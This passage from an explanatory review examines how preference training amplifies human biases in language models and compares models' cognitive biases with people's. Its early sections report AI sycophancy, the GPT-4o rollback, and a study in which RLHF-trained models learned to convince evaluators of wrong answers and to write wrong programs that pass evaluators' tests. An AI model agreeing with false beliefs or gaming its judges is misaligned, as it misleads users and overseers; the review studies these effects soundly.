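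Feedback from a product's own users has that arrangement. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. The incident fits the theory, although a single update can't show how much of the change came from biased ratings.

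Sycophancy also differs from an ordinary misconception because the model's errors change with the person asking. Someone who wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat will usually give everyone the same answer. But raters can favour agreement with users on either side of a question, so a reward model trained on their judgments can learn to score agreement highly whichever view the user holds.

### Tests of the amplification theory

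Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from TruthfulQA and from TriviaQA, a trivia test, and added a user's opinion. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests, with some doubt, that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

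The researchers next increased the optimisation pressure by drawing more and more answers from a model and keeping only the highest-scoring one. The model's sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the central prediction, and also means the same reward made the model more truthful on most of the prompts.

The 30 to 40% figure is rough. The instruction to support the user also told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong. This probably made those answers more assertive, and the reward models may have been responding to that tone. Some prompts, such as one in which the user guesses the model's favourite colour, contained no false belief. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers often use much larger ones.

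A separate experiment shows how steep the amplification can be. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated raters who chose between a sound answer and one that reflected a cognitive bias. When the simulated labels were evenly split, the trained model gave the sound answer 47.9% of the time. When the labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four, the figure was 1.8%. A model that copied the raters' proportions would have given the sound answer 25% of the time. (Whether real models get their classic cognitive biases at this stage is a separate question, which simulated raters can't settle.)

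### When raters cannot tell whether an answer is right

Raters who like agreement may still know the right answer, but when raters don't know it, training could select for answers that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, now several generations old, and asked people to judge the output before and after training.

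In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

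For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from general votes between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who had relied on two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's.

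| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than chance. Evaluators put in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

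The programs show most clearly how a model's errors can shift toward those its judges miss. Evaluators often began by looking for common slips, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, so its mistakes were less like an ordinary programmer's. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote while failing most of the official ones.

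The reading results are much weaker than they first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports serious flaws in the code. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models received none of the passage. When the critics repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

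They then reran the setting with general preferences, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50%, the level of guessing. When they kept the newer set-up but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

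Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source either. That is true of some rating work, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never mentioned it. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which might have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test how much this mattered.

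The two studies are easier to reconcile if the outcome depends on what the judge can see. A judge without the passage can reward only a plausible argument, so training improves the arguments, but a judge who has the passage can often recognise the right answer, so training improves accuracy. If so, training for approval makes a model better at a task to the extent that raters can recognise success, even if they couldn't do the task well themselves.

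### Biases in newer reward models

Reward models have improved since then, but they still respond to features other than correctness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models, four of them close to the best available.

Length is the classic example. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, one concise (about 170 words) and one padded (about 480). The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually ranked the padded answer above the wrong one. Several newer reward models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the bias toward long answers, had the opposite bias. They were more likely to rank a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy.

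All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. A language model trained on these scores would get higher scores for stating a guess confidently than for hedging it.

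To test for bias toward agreeing with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions on which the reward model ranked the right answer first when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the four newer models reached 58%.

Some of these flaws do not come from human judgment. The scores also depended on an answer's position in a list and, slightly, on how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. Raters have no obvious reason to favour the style of one small open model over another. Some of what preference training teaches is therefore an accident of how the reward model learned, and people do not share those preferences or the errors that result.

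### Can developers correct the reward?

If the bias is in the reward, a developer might subtract it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing is a fixed penalty on agreement with false beliefs. In the worked example, the penalty would be 0.20, the same size as the gap, and the model would go back to agreeing half the time. They haven't tried this in training. To apply the penalty, a developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement and would need to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

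Fein and colleagues tried to correct biases in real reward models. In each model, they found the pattern of activity that distinguished, say, long answers from short ones, and removed it. This reduced the biases about length and doubt, and in some of the models the bias about position, and it lowered scores on a general test of reward models by less than one percentage point. The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as less agreement with their right ones.

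A correction that works as intended can still cause problems elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted points for every token it wrote. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have thought the correction had succeeded. Training with the same reward model but no length penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

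Dropping hedges was probably an easy way to shorten answers, because hedges take up words and reward models tend to score them lower anyway. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. The difficulty of detecting such a shift extends beyond this experiment. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removes a bias or moves the pressure to another one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. To tell the difference, a developer has to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure several traits of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting reward bias and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias.

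Another approach is to give suspect ratings less weight. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability that each simulated choice reflected a cognitive bias, and reduced that choice's influence on the reward model accordingly. When the labels favoured the biased answer three to one, the trained model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% under standard training and 42.4% before any of this training. So mostly biased labels can still improve a model if there is a way to identify the biased ones.

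The method's success depended heavily on that condition. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judging model recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with standard training. For the four kinds on which it was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Real raters' biases may also be harder to spot than the simulated ones, which the researchers built from known examples with a sound answer for comparison. A bias that neither the raters nor the judging model can recognise would affect the reward without any reduction.

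## Psychology tests given to models: which human biases appear

Many people share the same cognitive biases, so testing a model for them is a natural way to look for human blind spots. Researchers give the model short written problems, called vignettes, that were used to show a bias in people, then compare the direction and size of the effect in the model and in people.

### How a bias test works

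The funding question with the 74% figure tests for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) generated 30,000 tests for 30 biases, including anchoring. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget to promote a new service package on social media.

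| Version | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" | 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% |
| Treatment | "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?", then the control question | The same |

The model answers each version in a separate conversation.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used items from this benchmark and scored the difference as

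s = k (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average option numbers in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means the model's answer shifted in the direction of the human bias. If a model picks 40% (option 5) without the anchor and 60% (option 7) with it, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. Malberg and colleagues usually divide by the larger of the two answers instead, which would give 2/7, or 0.29, for the same shift, so scores from the two papers are not on the same scale.

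Neither paper gave its items to people, so the scores show only the direction of a bias, not whether its size is human-like.

### Results from older models

Early studies found many of the classic biases in models, although the models' mistakes often differed from people's.

Content effects are changes in reasoning accuracy caused by what a problem is about rather than its logic. Suppose all students read, and some people who read are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, and people often notice this. Many more people accept the same invalid argument when "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", which makes the conclusion believable. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that people and all the models they tested, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, were more accurate on newly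 written arguments when the logically correct answer was also the believable one.

Lampinen and colleagues also used the Wason selection task, which tests how people check a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Only D and 7 could reveal a violation, but people tend to choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. People and most of the models did better when the rule described a realistic situation. When the models made mistakes, they were less likely than people to choose the two cards the rule mentions, and more likely to choose a card the rule doesn't apply to, such as F. This difference depended partly on how the researchers scored the models' answers, but it suggests that a model can share a human bias and still make different mistakes.

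A bias can also appear and later disappear as models develop. For *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When asked how long the bats took to fill half the cave, it is tempting to answer 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

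| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Models smaller than these rarely gave the tempting answer, because most of their replies were evasive or made no sense. So the bias appeared once models could follow the puzzles, grew stronger than in people, and then vanished. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, but that explains only part of the change. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to answer without reasoning. Practice on similar puzzles may explain more. On one type of puzzle, the older GPT-3 model went from 0% to 78% correct after it saw 30 solved examples.

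In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 classic problems, ten times each, and recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it was one a person would typically give. Only about a fifth of the wrong answers were those predicted by human bias. Most of the others came from faulty logic or arithmetic, and the same model often gave different answers to the same problem. Three Llama 2 models made more than half of the mistakes, but the share of human-like errors was similar for the strongest model, GPT-4, at five of 23 wrong answers.

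Malberg and colleagues, by contrast, found each of their 30 biases in at least some of 20 models, usually in the human direction. The anchoring score was positive in 19 of the 20 models and averaged 0.39. These results are compatible with the many non-human mistakes that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi recorded, because an answer on a scale can only move toward the human one or away from it, while an open-ended answer can go wrong in many more ways. A positive bias score is therefore weaker evidence of human-like reasoning than an open-ended wrong answer that matches the human one.

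### Biases that match or exceed people's

Newer models still show anchoring. Kraishan tested seven models from 2025 or later, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on six biases, with five items per bias. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans. It was positive in every model and averaged 0.16, about a sixth of the answer scale.

Kraishan mainly wanted to know whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Many psychologists attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If written-out reasoning works like deliberation, a model that reasons for longer should be less biased. Kraishan asked the reasoning models to use at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and compared them with versions that answer directly. Bias did not reliably shrink in any model as reasoning grew longer, and the anchor had as much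 effect after the longest reasoning as after none.

The amount of reasoning in this experiment varied less than the token limits did. Claude used about 620 tokens on average at the highest setting. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model often exceeded the lowest limit. So the experiment can't show what happens when models reason for much longer. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, and with so few items this could be chance.

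Omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, is stronger in models than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Three of their studies compared models with people, so the result covers the size of the bias as well as its direction. In a fourth study, they investigated where the bias comes from.

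Models exaggerate a human bias even more on the Stroop test, a classic measure of attention. A person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. The word interferes, so people are slower and sometimes say "red". Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. On the Stroop test, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% when word and colour matched to 92.5% when they conflicted, while the models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. On the conflicting items, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

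The models therefore made the same mistake as people, but about nine times as often. Time pressure can't be the reason, because the models had no deadline. But the format might contribute. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written colour label, so a model had to choose between two words, while a person sees a word and a colour.

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) found in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that leading models also failed on a colour version of the Stroop test as the list of words grew longer. According to the news site Digital Today, in one case accuracy stayed at about 76% for lists of up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40 words. The main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed only limited improvement in follow-up tests. People take longer when a word conflicts with its colour, but they can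 still name the colour (heise online, *Stroop effect*).

Patel and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism in these models lacks executive control, the ability to suppress a habitual response when it conflicts with the task. Their test can't support so broad a claim, because a failure in existing models doesn't show that different training couldn't fix it. Results are also mixed on the related flanker task, in which a person responds to the central symbol in a row and ignores its neighbours. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that models were nearly perfect when the neighbours called for the same response, but only about 40 to 60% accurate when they called for a different one, well below people. Hou and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with conflicting neighbours raising the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that was not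 statistically reliable. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* used letters that the models had to translate into key presses, while Hou and colleagues used arrows, so the extra step may have caused some of the errors.

In a later abstract of the first study, de Langis et al. (2026) report that models usually exceed human norms on working-memory tasks, but that a larger working memory was not associated with better attentional control. They suggest that reasoning models don't yet fully compensate for this weakness but might in future.

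### Biases that are weaker, absent or reversed

The human errors on the Wason task have nearly disappeared in some recent models. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave three problems to 169 people and three models in English, Hebrew and Russian. Their version of the Wason task used an airport rule that passengers flying abroad must show a passport. One passenger is flying abroad to London, one is taking a domestic flight to Boston, one has shown a passport and one has shown an ID card. The airport agent needs to check only the passenger to London and the one with the ID card.

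Another problem tested the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The question was whether the letter R is more often the first or the third letter of a word. Words that start with R are easier to think of, but R is more common as the third letter. Grander and colleagues used the equivalent letters in Hebrew and Russian, which are also more common as the third letter.

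| Problem and language | People correct | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport rule, English | 19% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Passport rule, Hebrew | 29% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Passport rule, Russian | 49% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Letter R, English | 24% | 59% | 72% | 95% |
| Letter R, Hebrew | 24% | 71% | 72% | 100% |
| Letter R, Russian | 36% | 94% | 43% | 70% |

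The models did better than people in every case except one, but each row is based on a single question. Grander and colleagues asked each model the same question 53 or 58 times, which measures how consistent its answers are, not how well it would do on similar questions. They also told the models, but not the people, to ignore anything they knew about famous puzzles, and nobody can be sure such an instruction works.

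Models show other biases too, but more weakly than people do. After studying a list of words, people often claim to recognise a related word that wasn't on it. In Hou and colleagues' data, people made this mistake 46 percentage points more often for related words than for unrelated ones, compared with 16 points for models. A model can reread the list in its prompt, so the smaller difference may reflect better access to the list rather than a different kind of memory.

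Some human biases seem to be reversed in models. Malberg and colleagues found two strong reversals on average. The models favored change where people prefer to leave things as they are (status quo bias), and they reversed investors' habit of selling assets that have risen and keeping those that have fallen (the disposition effect).

Kraishan reported more reversals. The largest reliable one, with an average score of −0.34, was in framing, where describing the same facts as gains or as losses changes people's choices. Scores for loss aversion, escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan) and confirmation bias were also negative in all seven models, but five items per bias were too few to establish a general reversal. The score for the sixth bias, availability, was close to zero. Kraishan suggests that preference training may have pushed models past neutrality. For loss aversion,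 Kraishan also raises the simpler possibility that the models only compare average payoffs. That would produce negative scores on these items because the models lack the human bias, not because they have the opposite one.

These findings conflict with those of Malberg and colleagues, who used the same benchmark and got average scores of 0.41 for framing and 0.33 for loss aversion. Kraishan points to the newer models, the small sample of items and the repeated sampling of each answer as possible reasons. A difference in formulas may also explain the conflict. Malberg and colleagues' usual formula multiplies k by the control answer minus the treatment answer, while Kraishan's multiplies it by treatment minus control. Kraishan took k from the benchmark, and if its value stayed the same, every bias that the benchmark scores with the usual formula would have the wrong sign. (Biases scored by distance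 from a reference number would not simply flip.) Kraishan states that positive scores mean the human direction, so the code may allow for this, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference. Other researchers can check, since Kraishan has released the data and code. Until they do, the reversals are much less certain than the result for anchoring, which both studies found in the human direction.

### Errors without a human counterpart

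Cheung and colleagues also found that models tend to answer "no" to moral questions, which people do not. This is easy to mistake for omission bias. Someone with omission bias would lean toward "no" when asked whether to report a colleague's misconduct, but toward "yes" when asked whether to keep quiet about it, because both answers favour inaction. A model that leans toward "no" would advise against reporting in the first case and against silence in the second, so its advice would depend on the wording. Researchers who used only the first wording would count this tendency as extra omission bias, so they need to ask both versions to separate the two.

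The order of the options can have a similar effect. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three older models chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79% of the time, when chance would give 37%. Option order affects people's survey answers too, but *CogBias* compared the models with chance, not with people, so its result can't show whether the tendency is an exaggerated human bias or something particular to models.

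Other differences appear only when researchers look beyond the effect a test was designed to measure. In the n-back task, a person sees a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one, say, two places back. People also mistakenly respond to lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. Hou and colleagues found that models, like people, respond to lures more often than to other non-matching letters. But the models also reported a match for 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people, and they barely distinguished real matches from lures.

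In the same study, models bet on whether an answer was right. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, including some that were accurate. The study had no human figure for comparison. On another task, people and models both rated their confidence, and the models' ratings were worse at predicting whether they were right. The models averaged 0.57 and people 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probabilities that models assigned to their answers predicted this about as well as people's ratings did, so part of the problem is how models report confidence.

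Changing the language can also change a model's errors in ways that don't match how people's errors change. In their third problem, Grander and colleagues asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. In the text collections they used, "no" is more common in English and Hebrew, and "yes" is more common in Russian. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 19% of the time in English and 100% in the other two languages. People were right 28% of the time in English, 67% in Hebrew and 19% in Russian. If Claude had simply learned the intuitions of each language's speakers, its accuracy in Russian should have been low.

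### Why would a model share a bias?

A model can show the same bias as people for at least three reasons. It may have learned the bias from human text or ratings, it may have memorized published test questions, or it may face some of the same constraints as people.

A model can pick up a bias from its training text when most writers share it, as early models picked up popular myths. Lampinen and colleagues consider this a possible source of content effects, because the training text contains many poor inferences from unfamiliar or unbelievable premises.

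They also offer an explanation that doesn't require the model to copy human bias. Most of what people experience and write is believable, so favouring believable conclusions helps people draw correct inferences and helps a model predict text. A similar account could apply to anchoring. In ordinary text, a number that appears just before an estimate is usually relevant to it, so a model should learn to use it. In the experiment, the number is irrelevant. On this account, the model and the person have adapted to the same world, and the model would acquire the bias even if nobody had ever written down a biased judgment.

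**Memory of published tests.** Textbooks and websites describe the classic experiments, often with both the typical mistake and the correct solution, so a model could reproduce either without working through the problem. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's results hint at this. GPT-4 solved the original Wason task nine times out of ten, but it solved a version rewritten to be easier for people only six times out of ten.

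Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested memory more directly by disguising famous probability puzzles. Performance fell by more than 20% on average. They then changed the Monty Hall problem to reverse its answer. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have the car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, but people tend to think switching makes no difference.

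In the new version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which only the contestant can recognise. The three doors hide this sheep, an ordinary sheep and a car. The host opens one of the other two doors, choosing at random if both hide sheep and never revealing the car, and the ordinary sheep is behind it. The contestant's door must therefore hide either the special sheep or the car. If it hides the special sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host could have revealed either sheep and would have revealed the ordinary one half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the special sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay.

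Several models nevertheless answered that the contestant should switch. That is the right answer to the original Monty Hall problem, where people usually make the mistake of staying with their first choice. A memorised answer can therefore hide a bias on the original question and cause a non-human mistake on an altered one. The 20% figure is approximate, because some strong models recognised the disguised puzzles, and rewriting a puzzle can make it harder for other reasons.

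**Constraints common to people and models.** People hear speech one word after another, and a language model processes text in order. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that this makes some biases unavoidable. Each token in a standard language model can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The share of its attention that token i gives to token j is A_ij. Wu and colleagues add up all the attention that position j receives across the model's layers and the n positions in the text:

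Φ(j) = Σ_layers Σ_{i=j}^{n} A_ij

If every token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the first token of a four-token text receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 units of attention per layer, and the last receives 0.25. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that early information must have extra influence, and that an anchor placed before a question must affect the answer.

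The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion. Real models don't divide their attention equally. If the third word of a three-word text attends almost entirely to the second, the second can receive more attention than the first. The theorem about early information shows only that reversing the order of some text will change the probability of some output, which is true of any system that can tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The theorem about anchoring concerns whether the anchor affects the answer at all, not whether it pulls the answer toward itself. Wu and colleagues also estimate a minimum effect of 3.2 nats, a unit of information, for a typical model. They call the estimate rough, but it can't be a true minimum for items like the budget question, because an answer with 11 options can carry at most ln 11, or about 2.4 nats.

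Wu and colleagues' experiments are more informative than their proofs. In 12 models, anchors tended to have less effect the later they came in an eight-sentence text. In an experiment with 289 people, anchoring was stronger when the anchor came before the background information than when it came after. In a second experiment, this difference was larger when people did the task while remembering a six-digit number. These results suggest that order affects anchoring in both models and people. Wu and colleagues also claim to have predicted the size of the human effect. They report a standardised effect of 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the averages and standard deviations in the same paragraph imply about 0.8.

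All 12 models had also learned from human text, so they could just as well have inherited their anchoring from it. To separate these explanations, researchers need experiments in which each explanation predicts a different result.

- New questions, and altered versions with a different correct answer, test for memory. If a bias is equally strong on questions that no model could have seen, memory of particular items can't be the cause. Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles and Lampinen and colleagues' arguments were new, so the biases they found are unlikely to be recitation, although a model could still have learned the general pattern from published examples.
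- Moving the anchor tests for an effect of order. A stronger test would compare standard models with ones that can read a text in both directions, after training both on the same data. If reading in order causes the bias, it should shrink in the second group.
- Training the same kind of model on data that contains no human judgments would separate inheritance from a constraint. The reverse experiment keeps the model the same and changes how much biased text it learns from.
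- Comparing languages can test inheritance when speakers of those languages differ in how biased they are. Grander and colleagues' results give a first, weak test. On the passport problem, people did much better in Russian than in English, but GPT-4o did much worse. On the letter problem, Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse in Russian, where people did better. Simple inheritance predicts the opposite in both cases, but one question per problem and small groups of volunteers can't rule it out.

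## Do people and models get the same questions wrong?

A person and a model can have the same bias score without sharing a single mistake. Suppose each answers 20 puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and each gives that answer on ten of them. If the person does so on the first ten and the model on the last ten, the model is right on every puzzle the person gets wrong. Finding this pattern requires comparing their answers question by question, because their average scores are identical.

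Researchers can check whether the same kinds of questions are hard for people and models, whether the same individual questions are hard for both, or whether both give the same wrong answers. A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at a more specific one.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of image-recognition networks with those of people. They drew on the psychologist David Green, who had argued that a theory of perception should predict people's response to each stimulus, not only their average response. The networks made much the same errors as one another, but not the same errors as people. On pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, ResNet-50 had a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, which was about ten times its kappa with people. CORnet-S matched people's errors no better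 than ResNet-50 did, and both matched them slightly less well than AlexNet, a network from 2012.

Newer vision models make mistakes more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people, but still less similar than people were to each other. On mildly distorted pictures, several models did come close to people on a stricter measure, which is how often two solvers choose the same label when both are wrong.

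### Everyday reasoning about cause and effect

For text, the most detailed comparison is *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), which tested 142 people and 46 models on short problems about everyday cause and effect, each with two possible answers. In one problem, soup is on the table and a person called Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people often answer that it gets warmer. In another, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, but many people answer that it is now south.

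People were right 71% of the time. Carelessness doesn't fully explain their errors, because members of a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same questions again. Details that shouldn't matter had a large effect. With coffee on the table instead of soup, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but with stew, fewer than 1% did.

The 433 problems fell into 11 categories, such as compass directions for nearby objects. Each category had problems that asked for the outcome and problems that asked for the cause, which makes 22 groups. For open-weight models, the researchers subtracted the model's score for the wrong answer from its score for the correct one. A difference of 0 means the model gives both answers the same probability, and a difference of 2 means it gives the correct answer about 7 times the probability of the wrong one. For gemma-4-12b, a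 small model from Google, the average difference in each group had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy in that group. People and the model both did best when an action had its usual effect and worse when the action left the object unchanged.

Gemma-4-12b was right 61% of the time overall, still less often than people. On questions about compass directions for nearby objects, its average difference was −7.3, or odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. People answered 58% of these questions correctly.

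The figure is also the most favourable one available. It comes from gemma-4-12b, which Studdiford and Lupyan highlighted because it fitted the human data best, although they found similar patterns across the other models. Each of the 22 averages covers about 20 problems, so differences on single problems largely cancel out. The match was weaker on individual problems, with a correlation of 0.40 in a follow-up that changed only irrelevant words, such as "coffee" to "stew".

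People don't fully agree with one another on single problems either. In 15 of the 22 groups, gemma-4-12b predicted individual participants' answers about as well as the other participants did. Much of the mismatch on single problems may therefore be ordinary variation between people.

The most accurate models' results were less like people's. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, but their results were worse predictors of people's results than those of several weaker models. Studdiford and Lupyan say this is because the models avoid mistakes that people often make.

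Some of these mistakes may come from how people interpret the stories rather than from faulty reasoning. More than 99% of people reject the official answer about the stew, perhaps because they assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat it. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely of two answers. If people and models give the same answers partly because they interpret the stories the same way, models have learned how people usually interpret a short story, which is a human-like trait but not a blind spot in reasoning about causes.

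### Which parts of the model produce the match?

Studdiford and Lupyan also wanted to know why models resemble people on these problems. A model might apply a general rule, such as "turning around doesn't change what is north of you", or it might respond to the particular objects and situation. The researchers looked for both in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. (The paper often calls them neurons.)

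1. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and therefore the answer, for instance "south" in place of "north". They wrote three more that changed only the content and left the answer the same, for instance a mountain in place of the painting.
2. They ran the model on the original problem but replaced the activity of one head with that head's activity on an altered version.
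3. They measured how much this changed the model's preference between the two answers. If changes of content had more effect than changes of relation, they classed the head as content-sensitive. In the opposite case they classed it as abstraction-sensitive.
4. They switched off more and more heads of one kind and checked how well the model still matched people.

The match with people fell sharply when the researchers switched off just a few content-sensitive attention heads. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. The combined results from 15 models showed the same pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models respond like people because the models match patterns, and they think people handle everyday problems the same way.

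The experiment shows that the match depends on content-sensitive heads, but it doesn't show that these heads have a special role in human-like errors. Switching them off also hurt the models' performance more than switching off other heads. A model that can no longer do the task will match people less, whatever the cause. Content-sensitive heads also tend to come earlier in the network, where damage can disrupt everything that follows. A fairer test would compare them with other heads from the same layers that matter equally for accuracy.

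The inference from models to people is even less secure, because nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain, so Studdiford and Lupyan rely on behaviour alone. They also couldn't inspect the models that outperformed people, so they can't tell whether those models use more abstract rules or just better patterns.

### Turning wrong answers into programs

When a problem has only two possible answers, a person and a model that both get it wrong always give the same wrong answer. The ARC puzzles allow a finer comparison because the solver has to draw the answer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

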